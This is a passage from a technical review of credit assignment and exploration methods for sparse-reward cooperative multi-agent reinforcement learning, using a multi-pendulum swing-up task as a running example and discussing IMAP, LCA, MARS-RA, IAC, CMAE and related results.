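The steps' shares add up to 1, and so do the agents' shares at each step. For example, if the outcome is 1, step 100's share is 0.02, and an agent's share of that step is 0.5, the agent earns 0.01 at that step. The model uses the end of the episode to set the shares, so the same push can get a different share in a success than in a failure.

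Kapoor and colleagues argue that adding these rewards to the original one leaves the best policies unchanged, because the rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. The argument has a gap, because a shaping potential must not depend on how the episode will end and must return to zero at the end, and theirs meets neither condition. Suppose the team succeeds 90% of the time and one agent gets a fifth of the credit. With the original reward included, its expected return is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. If it could raise its share to a half through behavior that cut the team's success rate to 80%, its expected return would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20. Agents can therefore gain by competing for shares, even though the shares always add up to the outcome.

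In practice, the method still beat AREL, STAS and an equal split of the reward in three football tasks and three combat tasks. In football, it matched or beat training on hand-designed rewards given at every step.

These tests were easier than the pendulum task in one important respect, because their outcomes had more detail than a win or a loss. Kapoor and colleagues added up ordinary dense rewards during each episode and gave the total at the end, so two failed attempts could still have different outcomes. Xiao and colleagues also used more detailed outcomes, and they note that AREL adds no ability to explore.

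### Ranking episodes instead of predicting their outcomes

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn from the order of the outcomes instead of their size. Their algorithm, IMAP, gives each agent two value functions. The first, qᵢ, estimates the value of the agent's action given its observation, and the second, vᵢ, estimates the value of the observation alone. The agent's reward is

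rᵢ = qᵢ(present observation, action) − γ vᵢ(next observation)

Rearranging the usual definition of value gives the immediate reward for an action. If an action is worth 2.0 and the situation it leads to is worth 1.5, then with γ = 0.99 the immediate reward must be 2.0 − 0.99 × 1.5, or 0.515.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents complete some episodes, and the algorithm stores them with their outcomes.
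2. It pairs episodes that had different outcomes and discards ties.
3. It combines the agents' rewards at each step into a team reward, using weights that add up to 1. The discounted sum of the team rewards is the episode's score.
4. It adjusts the q functions and the weights so that the better episode in each pair gets the higher score. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives the first episode a 73% chance of being the better one.
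5. It adjusts the v functions so that their weighted sum follows the values of the better actions in the stored data.
6. It holds all of these fixed and updates the policies with the clipped method that MAPPO uses. A shared critic learns from the team reward, but each agent's advantage uses that agent's own reward, and the agent's weight scales its update.

The last step changes which actions are encouraged. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and earn rewards of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, so the team reward, their weighted sum, is 0.16. If we ignore the critic, MAPPO would encourage all three actions equally, while IMAP would discourage the second agent's action.

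Ranking also suits threshold outcomes better than matching a total does. Suppose each of three agents scores 1 if its rod is upright at the end and 0 otherwise, and the episode's score is the average. A successful episode then scores 1 and a failed one at most 2/3. This score ranks every success above every failure, even though it gives many failures the wrong value. An agent that has learned to hold its rod up would earn credit even while both teammates were failing, which a difference reward could not provide. But the model needs successes to learn such a score. With only one or two, it may instead reward an accidental feature of them, such as where the rods started.

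### When individual rewards serve the team

If each agent makes only one decision, the individual updates follow the learned team score exactly, on average. Over many steps they can diverge from it, because an agent's action may change the situations its teammates face later, and therefore their rewards. The agent's own reward doesn't include this effect.

The form of the rewards limits this drift. When we add up one agent's discounted rewards over an episode, most of the v terms cancel, leaving the value of the starting observation plus the discounted sum of q − v at each step. If v always equals the average of q under the agent's current policy, these differences average zero, and teammates cannot change the expected total. The individual updates then follow the learned team score. This also holds if v is wrong by the same amount in every situation at a given step. The updates drift when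 the error varies with the situation and teammates can influence which situation comes next.

This result applies when the algorithm uses full returns (λ = 1). Lower values of the setting λ make it rely more on the critic's estimates. Bui and colleagues trained with λ = 0.95, which adds a second source of drift, the difference between the shared critic and each agent's v.

With full returns, separate pendulums would avoid the drift altogether, because no agent can change what its teammates observe. But the guarantee covers only the learned score, so if the algorithm has learned a poor score from the rankings, the updates will follow it.

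### How well IMAP worked

Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles, where the team received only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. They also tested it on multi-agent MuJoCo, which divides a simulated robot's joints among agents, and gave each episode's total reward at the end. They trained every method for 10 million steps with five random seeds.

The table compares four training methods. The first is MAPPO trained on only the final outcome. The second learns a reward from the same kind of rankings but predicts it directly instead of using q and v. The third uses IMAP's q and v functions but gives all agents the same advantage. The fourth is the full method.

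| Task | MAPPO | Direct reward model | IMAP, shared advantage | Full IMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v 5 (% won) | 0.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Protoss, 10 v 10 (% won) | 0.0 | 21.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 (% won) | 32.0 | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Zerg, 10 v 11 (% won) | 4.6 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper (return) | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |
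| Reacher (return) | −489 | −358 | −317 | −182 |

The full method had the highest average on all nine battle scenarios and all four robots. In the battles, most of the improvement came from learning a reward for every step. Giving agents separate advantages added only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, which is often less than the variation between seeds. Separate advantages helped more on some robots, including Hopper, where three agents each control one joint. The comparison between reward models also slightly favours IMAP because it runs extra training updates for its v functions.

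In four of the nine scenarios, MAPPO won no battles, while IMAP won 20% to 44%. IMAP cannot learn a ranking from losses alone, so its agents must have won occasionally before they became competent. MAPPO may also have had a few early wins, but only IMAP stores its comparisons and can learn from them repeatedly.

IMAP's advantage over earlier redistribution methods is smaller. In three combat tasks that gave the total reward at the end, it scored 13.6, 10.0 and 19.8, compared with 13.2, 9.6 and 19.9 for TAR². These differences are within the variation between seeds. MAPPO scored only 3.4, 4.4 and 8.5, so spreading the outcome over the episode mattered much more than the choice between IMAP and TAR².

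### Testing the credit itself

A higher win rate does not show that each agent received the right credit. To examine credit separately, Bui and colleagues used a small relay in which two agents take turns making four yes-or-no decisions, and the team earns 1 only if all four are correct. They froze ten trained models and shifted the agents' value functions by amounts that cancelled in the weighted sum. This left the team reward, the critic and the policies unchanged, but it changed the direction of the agents' updates.

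Shifting q alone changed the updates 19 times as much as shifting q and v together (0.115 compared with 0.006 on a normalised scale), which is the ratio the theory predicts for λ = 0.95. The researchers also checked their limit on the drift at 440 stages of training, using full returns. The largest drift was about a quarter of the limit.

Another test used games in which four agents each acted once, including one game where all four had to succeed. Before any shifts, the updates pointed towards better performance on the real task in all 180 partly or fully trained cases. The researchers then applied shifts of several sizes to the final models. In 122 of 480 cases, the updates pointed away from better performance, although the team score was unchanged. An engineer therefore cannot verify individual credit by checking only whether the model ranks episodes correctly. Because the shifts were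 artificial, the test does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong.

### When every episode fails

IMAP discards ties, so it learns nothing about the reward until the team has had two different outcomes. Suppose 0.1% of episodes succeed. The chance that a batch of 100 contains at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

About nine batches in ten therefore contain only failures. The first success takes 1,000 episodes on average, with a 5% chance of taking more than 3,000. After the first success, a batch of failures can still be useful because IMAP can compare them with the stored success.

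Other redistribution methods have the same problem. TAR² divides an outcome of zero into shares of zero, while AREL and STAS can fit a set of failed episodes perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. A reward of −1 for failure does not help, since all the episodes still have the same outcome.

For the pendulums, even 0.1% is optimistic, because random torques will almost never keep three rods up for two seconds.

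A more detailed outcome lets a ranking method distinguish many more pairs of episodes. Suppose the team's outcome depends only on the last step, and the rods' angles are random. Two episodes then have different outcomes only 0.05% of the time if the designer records whether all three rods are up, but 30% of the time if the designer records how many are up. Counting rods is the partial credit described earlier, and it carries the same risk that agents settle for two rods, but IMAP can learn from it without the designer choosing how much reward each rod earns.

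### Using a language model to compare situations

Another way to get comparisons before the first success is to use a language model that has some prior knowledge of the task. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LCA. The model reads a description of the team's goal and of the situation before and after an agent's action, with that agent labeled "ego" and the others "teammate". It judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team, assuming that its teammates act as well as they can. This assumption prevents an agent from getting credit for making up for an idle teammate.

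The algorithm fits a score to these judgements much as IMAP fits scores to rankings of episodes. The agent's reward is the score after its action minus the score before it. Repeating each question reduces the effect of inconsistent answers. If two of the model's four answers favour the later situation, the best-fitting score difference for that pair is 0. If three do, it is ln 3, or about 1.1.

In one task, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. With rankings from GPT-4o, they reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than with the team reward or simple individual rewards. Rankings from a small 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not produce a useful policy. With a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, the agents learned more slowly, but querying the model twice about each pair was enough to reach the best return.

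Lin and colleagues also deliberately corrupted correct rankings. With one answer per pair and 30% of answers wrong, the agents failed at the switch task. With four answers per pair and 20% of them wrong, the agents reached the best return. These errors were random, so repeated answers tended to correct them. A model that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case asking it again will not help.

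LCA's rewards resemble potential-based shaping but lack its guarantee. They leave out the discount factor, and an agent that stays still receives 0 even if its score changes. If a teammate's move lowers an idle agent's score by 1, the idle agent receives no penalty and can then earn 1 by moving to restore the score. In principle, two agents could repeat this indefinitely.

### Using a multimodal model to compare agents

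*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to compare agents instead of situations. The model receives images from two robots' cameras and judges which robot is contributing more to the team, or whether they are equal. The algorithm queries the model about each pair in both orders, because the order of the images can affect the answer. It then fits a score to each robot's wins and ties, and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each number becomes that robot's potential, which is set to zero at the end of the episode.

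The researchers tested this on teams of two to four simulated robots, which temporarily left the task when their batteries ran out. The team received +1 for finishing and −1 for a collision or running out of time. The table gives the success rates after 50 million steps.

| Task | MAPPO alone | MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots pass through a doorway | 2% | 52% |
| Three robots herd sheep | 6% | 68% |
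| Four robots collect balls | 3% | 46% |

Asking the same model to score every robot directly made learning less stable and results worse overall. The researchers also trained two robots in a simulated copy of a room, then ran them in the real room, where they got through the doorway in 16 of 25 attempts.

Wang and colleagues checked the comparisons against a detailed reward available in the simulator. GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%. Three smaller Qwen models scored between 43% and 52%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. Mistakes were most common when both cameras faced a wall. Better models and more comparisons per pair both improved the robots' success rates.

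Because MARS-RA uses true potential-based shaping, a mistaken judge should not change which policies are best. It can still slow learning, especially if the shaping rewards are large. When these rewards were five times as large, success on the doorway task fell from 52% to 40%.

The method is limited because it rewards relative progress. If three pendulum agents are judged equal, each has a potential of 1/3. If all three then improve by the same amount, their potentials stay the same, so the shaping gives them no credit for what they achieved together.

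### Does a pendulum team need a judge?

A pendulum's angle and speed are easy to measure, so a multimodal model would add computation and errors but no useful information. Comparing each pair of agents in both orders at each of 200 steps takes 1,200 queries per episode with three agents and 18,000 with ten.

The model might also rank the wrong rod higher. Suppose one rod is passing the bottom at 8 radians per second and another is at rest on the horizontal. The second is higher, but the first has enough energy to reach the top without the motor. A model that ranked the rods by height would reward the wrong agent. GPT-4o had similar trouble with the physics in one of Lin and colleagues' tasks, where five pistons had to push a ball along. The agents learned more slowly than they did with a simple ranking rule that the researchers had written by hand.

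That rule also worked about as well as GPT-4o in the switch task. For the pendulums, the energy-based potential described earlier can guide the agents from the first episode. A judge is more useful when people can recognise progress but would struggle to write a formula for it, such as when one robot waits at a doorway to let another through.

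## Exploring together until the team first succeeds

Every method for assigning credit needs the team to succeed at least occasionally, and most teams explore by adding random noise to their actions until they do. This noise is inefficient for the pendulums because each agent draws a new random torque at every step, so its pushes largely cancel out and its rod stays low. The agents also draw their torques independently, so the few rods that swing up rarely do so at the same time.

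Better exploration by individual agents raises the team's chance of success disproportionately, because that chance is the product of the agents' individual chances. If a change in the noise doubles the chance that each rod is up, three rods are up together eight times as often, and five rods 32 times as often.

### Noise that lasts longer than one step

Suppose a rod hangs at rest and its agent picks a new torque at every step, at random from the motor's full range. Over 200 steps the rod gains, on average, only about 10% of the energy it needs to reach the top. If the agent keeps each random torque for eight steps, it gains about 65%. If it keeps each one for 32 steps, which is a full swing, it gains almost nothing, because the motor takes out in one half of the swing what it put in during the other. (These figures follow from the pendulum equation. They treat the swings as small, so they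 are rough for the larger ones.)

Researchers describe the persistence of noise by colour. White noise is independent from step to step, pink noise changes more slowly, and red noise more slowly still. The power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, where β is 0 for white, 1 for pink and 2 for red. At about 0.6 cycles per second, the frequency at which the Gym pendulum swings, pink noise has about 3.5 times the power of white noise of the same overall strength, and red noise about 2.6 times. Pink noise is therefore probably the best of the three for swing-up, since red noise has more of its power in pushes that last longer than a swing.

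Experiments on other tasks also favour persistent noise, but differ on how persistent it should be. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which pink noise worked best for algorithms that learn from stored experience. For PPO, the single-agent method behind MAPPO, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends β = 0.5, between white and pink. *Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) tested 49 schedules that changed the noise colour during training, on four sparse-reward tasks with a robot arm and a robot hand. With red noise, the robots learned as efficiently as with pink and moved with almost half the jerk, so the paper recommends fading towards red. This advice may not carry over to pendulums, because an arm has no natural swing to pump.

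An agent can also persist with a plan instead of a torque. Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018), in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a cart whose pole starts hanging down. The reward was 1 only when the pole was within about 18° of upright and nearly still, with the cart near the centre of its track. Agents that pooled their experience across 100 parallel copies of the task and took a random action a tenth of the time never received a reward.

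The researchers then gave each agent a random seed that stayed fixed throughout training. The seed set the agent's initial value estimates and added a small, fixed error to each reward in the pooled data. An agent whose errors made some region look promising kept heading there until the data corrected its estimates. With seeds, the agents quickly learned to balance the pole.

Each agent in that experiment had its own cart and pole, so one agent's success was enough to teach all of them. Different seeds helped by sending the agents in different directions. In a pendulum team, the rods must all be up at the same time, so it makes more sense to vary the seed between copies of the whole team than between the agents in one copy.

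### The interactive actor-critic

Ma and colleagues designed an algorithm for agents that explore separately, the interactive actor-critic (IAC), and the multi-pendulum task is one of the tests they built for it. During training, agent i applies the torque

μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ + Lᵢη

Here μᵢ is the output of agent i's own policy, and σᵢεᵢ is noise that the agent draws for itself. The number η is noise that all the agents share, and Lᵢ determines how strongly and in which direction η moves agent i. A separate network calculates every Lᵢ from the full state. IAC draws both kinds of noise anew at each step, so it does nothing to make exploration persist.

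Suppose the three values of L are 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, and every σ is 0.5. When η is 1, the shared noise pushes the first two rods by 0.8 one way and the third by 0.6 the other way. The covariance between two agents' torques is the product of their L values, so the first two torques have a correlation of 0.72, and each has a correlation of −0.65 with the third.

Fully describing the noise of ten agents would take 55 variances and covariances. IAC uses a low-rank approximation, which needs only ten values of L and ten of σ when there is one shared number. IAC allows several shared numbers, but Ma and colleagues used one.

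At each step, the agents also receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to α times the entropy of the joint policy. Entropy measures how spread out the team's torques are, and α is 0.01 for the pendulums. More noise of either kind raises the entropy. But for a given amount of noise on each agent, entropy is highest when the agents' noises are independent, so the policy has to learn any useful correlation from the critic.

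The critic first calculates a value for each agent from that agent's observation and action, together with a weighted sum of its teammates' observations and actions. It learns the weights by attention, which compares the agents' encoded inputs and gives more weight to the teammates that seem most relevant. A QMIX mixing network then combines the agents' values into a team value.

To update the policies, the algorithm draws new noise for stored situations, uses the critic to estimate how the team value would change with each torque, and adjusts μ, σ and L together. After training, the engineer sets both noises to zero. Each agent then applies μᵢ, which depends only on its own observation.

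### What shared noise can do for unrelated rods

Rods that always moved together would succeed far more often than independent ones, but shared noise does not make them move together, because they start in different positions. A push adds energy to a rod only if it is in the direction the rod is moving, and three unrelated rods all move the same way only 25% of the time, or 0.2% for ten rods. On the remaining steps, the same push speeds up some rods and slows others.

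Until the first reward arrives, the critic has no information from which to learn the signs of L. After that, since L depends on the full state, the network could learn to match its sign to each rod's direction of motion. The shared noise would then raise or lower the energy of every rod at once, and the rods would reach the top together more often. But pushing each rod in its direction of motion is already most of the solution to the swing-up, and the policies could apply that rule without noise.

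Shared noise is more useful when the reward depends on how the agents' actions relate. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game in which two agents each choose a number and the reward peaks at (4, 3) and (−6, −6). The two numbers are equal or nearly equal at both peaks, so agents that vary their choices together should find them sooner. In their example, correlated noise puts about 12 times as much probability near each peak as independent noise. However, the independent noise is also much smaller for one of the agents. If it were as large as the correlated noise for both agents, the ratio would be between two and three.

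### How strong the 2021 results are

Ma and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the results as learning curves. On the multi-pendulum task, IAC clearly beat MADDPG and MAAC, an earlier method whose critic also uses attention. So did two simpler methods with a mixing network, one with IAC's critic but no shared noise and the other with neither shared noise nor attention. The mixing network therefore seems to explain most of the gap.

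The paper also reports this comparison for another task, in which three agents chase a prey. IAC reached the target score 295,000 steps sooner than the simplest mixing method, but only 60,000 steps sooner than the version without shared noise.

With three pendulums, Ma and colleagues plotted the covariances between the agents' torques at steps 1, 20, 40 and 60. The covariances were irregular at first and ended up positive. They conclude that the agents had learned to act alike because they share an objective. This is weak evidence, because with one shared number, all the covariances are positive whenever the three L values have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. The settings also list a factor of 10⁻⁶ for the private part of the covariance. If that was the size of the private noise, nearly all the noise was shared, and the entropy bonus would have enlarged L whatever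 its signs.

The paper calls these training steps, but the algorithm makes no updates until it has stored 256 steps. They may instead be steps within one episode, in which case the covariances became regular as the rods came up.

The team in the main comparison must have found some rewards early on. IAC stores 500,000 steps, or 2,500 episodes. By the uniform-angle estimate, an untrained team of three would earn a reward on up to about 130 of those steps, and roughly one training batch in 15 would include a rewarded step. An algorithm that reuses its experience can learn from rewards this rare.

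The experiments with larger teams used a different reward, which gave the agents 0.1 when one rod was in the band, 0.2 when three were, and 0.5 when all were. IAC's performance held up as the number of pendulums grew, while the version without shared noise got worse. But untrained agents with five pendulums receive the new reward on about 28% of steps instead of one in a million. The test therefore shows that IAC can coordinate larger teams with partial credit, but not whether it can find a pure threshold reward.

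Ma and colleagues also did not train each agent on a reward for its own rod, which is the obvious comparison when the pendulums are separate. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the task's difficulty IAC removed.

Few later papers appear to have used this task. Those with many pendulums mostly study separate tasks where learning one can help with another. *Fully Distributed Actor-Critic Architecture for Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains on 25 pendulums of different masses and lengths, and *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shares data among 80 pendulums in different winds. Neither gives a reward for having all the rods upright at once.

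### One plan for a whole episode

MAVEN, a method from 2019, keeps a team exploring in one direction for a whole episode. At the start of each episode, a higher-level policy picks a code, which every agent receives as an extra input until the episode ends. Different codes produce different team behaviours, so the agents try one joint plan for 200 steps instead of changing direction at each step. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports that the MAVEN paper showed QMIX with ordinary random actions exploring slowly and settling on poor policies.

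For pendulums, a shared plan can bring the first success sooner for the same reason a shared network can. With copies of a single network, the engineer has to start several runs to get this benefit, but using a new code for each episode provides it within one run.

But the codes have to produce useful behaviours, and Ma and colleagues think it is extremely hard to guarantee that they will be valid and diverse. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) adds that MAVEN does not encourage agents to visit new states and must still search the space of joint behaviours to learn the codes.

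### Searching small parts of the state together

Liu and colleagues direct the search towards states the team has rarely visited. Their method, CMAE, relies on the fact that a reward often depends on only a small part of the state. If two agents have to push a heavy box to a wall, only the box's position matters, so the team should try different box positions and ignore most combinations of agent positions.

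CMAE starts without information about which part of the state matters. It begins with single components, such as one coordinate of the box, and counts how often each value has occurred. It tends to choose components whose values have been covered least evenly, then picks a rarely seen value from stored experience as a goal for the whole team. Separate exploration policies train to reach the goal, while the main policies train only on the real reward. As training continues, the method adds pairs of components, then triples.

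A shared goal also keeps agents from repeating joint actions. Two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions. They can try all nine in nine steps if they coordinate, but need about 25 steps on average if they choose at random. This speedup grows only with the logarithm of the number of joint actions, so most of the benefit has to come from searching fewer components.

On three sparse grid tasks, including the box, CMAE succeeded every time within three million steps, while all the other methods scored zero. In two small StarCraft scenarios with rewards only at the end, it won 48% and 44% of battles, compared with at most 12% and 20% for the other methods. When it had to search the full state, its win rate in the first scenario fell from 48% to 9%. In a harder scenario, every method scored zero.

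The pendulum reward depends on every angle, so the search can't leave any of them out. Searching the angles alone is still much easier than searching angles and speeds together. If we divide each angle and speed into 16 ranges, three pendulums have 4,096 combinations of angles but almost 17 million full states. Liu and colleagues never searched more than three components at once, which would be just enough for the angles of three pendulums.

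### Treating every outcome as a goal

A team can also learn from episodes that miss the goal. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, the designer specifies the desired joint state, and the agents learn to reach joint states in general. After each episode, the algorithm treats a joint state that the team reached as if it had been the goal. A critic learns to distinguish the joint states that followed an agent's action from joint states picked at random. Each agent then chooses actions that the critic estimates will make the desired state more likely.

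Agents trained with this approach won some battles in four StarCraft scenarios where agents trained with the other methods on the same sparse signal never won. In a fifth scenario, the approach nearly tripled the win rate. Each agent judged its actions from its own observations, without a shared critic that observed the whole state.

The method seems well suited to the pendulums, although the researchers did not test it on them. When only one rod comes up in an episode, that rod's agent can still learn which torques raised it. The critic would have to combine what it had learned about separate rods to evaluate a state it had never seen, with all of them upright. That should be possible because the rods are independent. The designer must specify the goal, which gives the agents much more information than a reward they never receive.

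### Rewarding influence

Another group of methods rewards agents for affecting things such as a teammate's behaviour or an object, before the team has received any shared reward. Two early versions reward agents for visiting places where their actions change what happens to a teammate. Both scored zero on the three sparse-reward tasks that Liu and colleagues used.

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such agents spread their influence too thinly. In their test task, two agents must push the same box to a wall. One agent pushing alone barely moves it, and the team receives 100 for success and −1 for failure. The method has three parts:

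- It measures how much the team's actions changed each component of the state, compared with what would have happened if one agent had acted at random.
- It keeps a running total of this influence for each component and pays more for adding to a large total.
- It gives more weight to components whose changes have so far shown little variety, such as the boxes' positions.

The running total encourages agents to finish a task they have started. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an influence of 0.5 per step, the reward for the eleventh push on a box is nearly five times the reward for the first. If the team switches to the other box, the reward drops back to the lower level.

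Only the full method solved the task. QMIX failed, as did three methods designed to improve exploration or coordination. One of those three gave agents a reward specifically for moving the boxes, so knowing what to influence was not enough. The full method also failed when either the running totals or the extra weight on neglected components was removed.

On a pendulum, a reward for changing the angle would favour torques that speed the rod up. This would help with the swing-up but interfere with balancing, so the designer would have to reduce the reward once the team began to succeed.

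*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for influencing what happens to its teammates over the next three steps. A learned model predicts the teammates' futures given the action the agent took, then repeats the prediction with up to 64 alternative actions. If the predicted futures differ a lot, the action was influential. The bonus also depends on whether the team's prospects improved at that step, which discourages the agent from influencing teammates just by getting in their way.

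MAGIC won 86% of battles on average across six StarCraft scenarios, compared with 78% for an earlier influence method and 73% for MAPPO. On a map with a narrow corridor, MAPPO won 55%. Rewarding influence over one step raised this to 73%, and looking three steps ahead raised it to 83%. Looking further ahead eventually lowered the win rate because the model's errors accumulated. Averaged over three maps, it fell from 89% with three steps to 68% with ten.

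MAPPO already won at least 47% of the battles in every scenario, so these results do not show that influence rewards can help a team reach its first success. These rewards could not help with separate pendulums, because an agent's true influence on its teammates is zero. A learned model would still predict small differences by mistake, and because MAGIC rescales its scores during training, the agents might end up optimizing for those errors.

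### Rewarding what each agent adds to the search

Agents that each look for new experiences on their own often search the same places. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* compares each agent's present observation with its previous one, as if the agent had stood still for a step while its teammates moved. A fixed random network compresses the observations into four numbers per agent. The algorithm chooses a search radius based on how close the team's joint situation is to earlier ones in the episode. It then counts how many of the agent's earlier observations lie within that radius of its present observation (n) and of its previous one (m). The raw score is

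ψ(n + 1) − ψ(m + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

The paper's algorithm gives higher rewards for unfamiliar observations, because it reverses the sign of the score before converting it to a positive number. An agent receives about 1.16 for moving from a place with five earlier observations nearby to one with two, and 0.38 for the opposite move. The paper instead describes the reward as higher when an agent's observation fits the team's joint behaviour.

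The researchers tested this in the rover task with teams of three to six rovers and a single point that all of them had to observe. The team reward was therefore 1 or 0, much like the pendulum team's. Rovers that maximised the variety of their own observations failed to observe the point, but rovers with the new reward learned to do so. Adding a bonus for individual variety sped up learning with two points but helped less with one. All results are averages over ten runs.

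Part of this success may come from where the agents received the bonus. In the rover task, the algorithm multiplied the bonus by the point's value and gave it only when a rover came within observing distance. This gives each rover partial credit for getting to the right place. The researchers left this out of three tasks with an opposing agent, and their method still beat individual exploration, so partial credit probably doesn't explain all of the success. They expect the method to become less effective in larger teams, because its estimates of familiarity become less accurate.

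### Preventing bonuses from undoing progress

An exploration bonus that helps a team find its first success can later draw agents away from the behavior that succeeded. If one pendulum agent lets its rod fall while trying something new, the whole team loses the reward. According to *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nearly all methods that add such bonuses use the same bonus weight for every agent throughout training.

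In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) make exploration depend on the team's performance instead. Their method, EFXplorer, gives each agent a target amount of novelty. At each step, it trains the agent on the smaller of the team's advantage and the amount by which the agent's expected novelty exceeds its target. If an action has a team advantage of −2 and exceeds the novelty target by 3, the agent learns to avoid that action, however novel it is. If the advantage is 1 and the agent is 0.5 short of its target, the agent learns to seek novelty.

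In one test, two groups of four agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Simply adding a novelty bonus worked well with a weight of 0.1 but worse with 0.02 or 1. EFXplorer needs no such weight and was consistently competitive across the tasks, with five runs each. Fixing the novelty target also caused failures, as a low target suppressed exploration and a high one disrupted the team's coordination.

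The corridor agents received a reward at every step based on their distance from their goals, so the team always had some performance to protect. EFXplorer would be much less useful before a first success. It raises the novelty targets only after episodes that score above a running reference, so the targets never rise if every episode scores zero. An engineer could use another method to find the first reward and then switch to EFXplorer.

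### Demonstrations

A recording of a successful attempt can replace much of the search. For separate pendulums, the designer can easily make a joint demonstration by recording one rod at a time, for example under a hand-designed swing-up controller, and combining the recordings. Drones carrying a shared load would have to be recorded together.

*Fill in the Blanks* (Basiri Azad and Boedecker, 2025) uses a few successful demonstrations to set an agent's initial value estimates. Suppose a demonstration shows three rods coming up at step 60 and staying up. With the +5 reward and a discount factor of 0.95, the value is about 5 at the start of the episode, 36 at step 40 and 100 at step 60. The agents start with these estimates instead of zeros, then correct them through their own experience. In the paper's tests, this sped up learning even when the demonstrations were few or imperfect.

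The recordings can be incomplete. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) uses demonstrations to guide exploration on a simulated four-legged robot. Performance declined slightly with fewer demonstrations and larger gaps between the recorded points, but even a single demonstration could give better results than the task reward alone.

Demonstrations can also supply the starting positions for a curriculum that begins near the goal. The demonstrator has passed through these positions, so there is no need to work out which ones are possible. *FlashRFCL* (2026) combines such a curriculum with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A pendulum team would need demonstrations from many starting positions, or a later training phase with random starts, because its rods can begin anywhere.

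All three methods were designed for single agents. In a team, a teammate can sometimes act as the demonstrator. *Sliced Multi-Marginal Optimal Transport* (2021) trained five pendulum agents under slightly different gravity, two of which received no reward for their own task. An extra reward encouraged all five to move through similar sequences of angles and speeds. The two agents without a task reward learned to swing up their rods as well as if they had received one. But the other three had dense rewards, so the two had competent teammates to copy. In a team with a threshold reward, at least one agent would first have to learn the swing-up some other way.

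## Checking that the team has learned, and why

The team reward alone does not show which agents have learned or why a team has failed. An engineer should therefore log four measures from the first episode:

- joint success, the share of steps on which every rod is up
- each rod's own success, even if the agents never train on it
- the share of episodes with any reward
- how long the team holds every rod up without a break

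A team success rate of 73% can come from three agents that each keep their rod up 90% of the time, independently of one another, or from two perfect agents and a third that succeeds 73% of the time. Every agent in the first team needs to balance a little better, while only the third agent in the second team needs to improve.

The engineer should compare these figures only over steps after the swing-up. If all three rods take the first 40 of 200 steps to come up and then stay up, each rod is up on 80% of steps and all three are up together on the same 80%, but multiplying the three rates gives 51%.

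Different behaviors can also produce the same average reward. An average of five rewarded steps per episode could mean that the rods pass briefly through the band together in every episode, or that the team holds them up throughout one episode in 40.

In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured how often teams with nearly equal scores behaved differently. Their agents chose among tasks spread over a grid, and when several chose the same task, all but the closest lost a turn. The researchers compared nine algorithms in pairs. In 121 pairs the average returns were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of these, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other.

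Measures of behaviour can also mislead on their own. In a warehouse task, Cardei and colleagues found that MAPPO's robots blocked each other far less often than IPPO's. But MAPPO's robots made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO's, and they blocked each other less largely because they did so little. Similarly, low torque can mean that a pendulum agent balances well or that its rod is hanging still.

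### A success criterion with disturbances

The AI Olympics with RealAIGym, a competition on real hardware, shows how much the definition of success matters. A controller has to swing up and balance a two-link arm using one motor, either at the elbow (the acrobot) or at the shoulder (the pendubot). Because there is only one controller, the competition does not test credit assignment between agents.

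*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 event. Each trial lasted ten seconds and succeeded if the tip ended above 90% of the arm's full height. Both motors added random torques during the trial. The table gives the acrobot results for the four finalists, all of which used reinforcement learning.

| Controller | Performance score in simulation | Robustness score in simulation | Successes on hardware |
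|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 0.24 | 10 of 10 |

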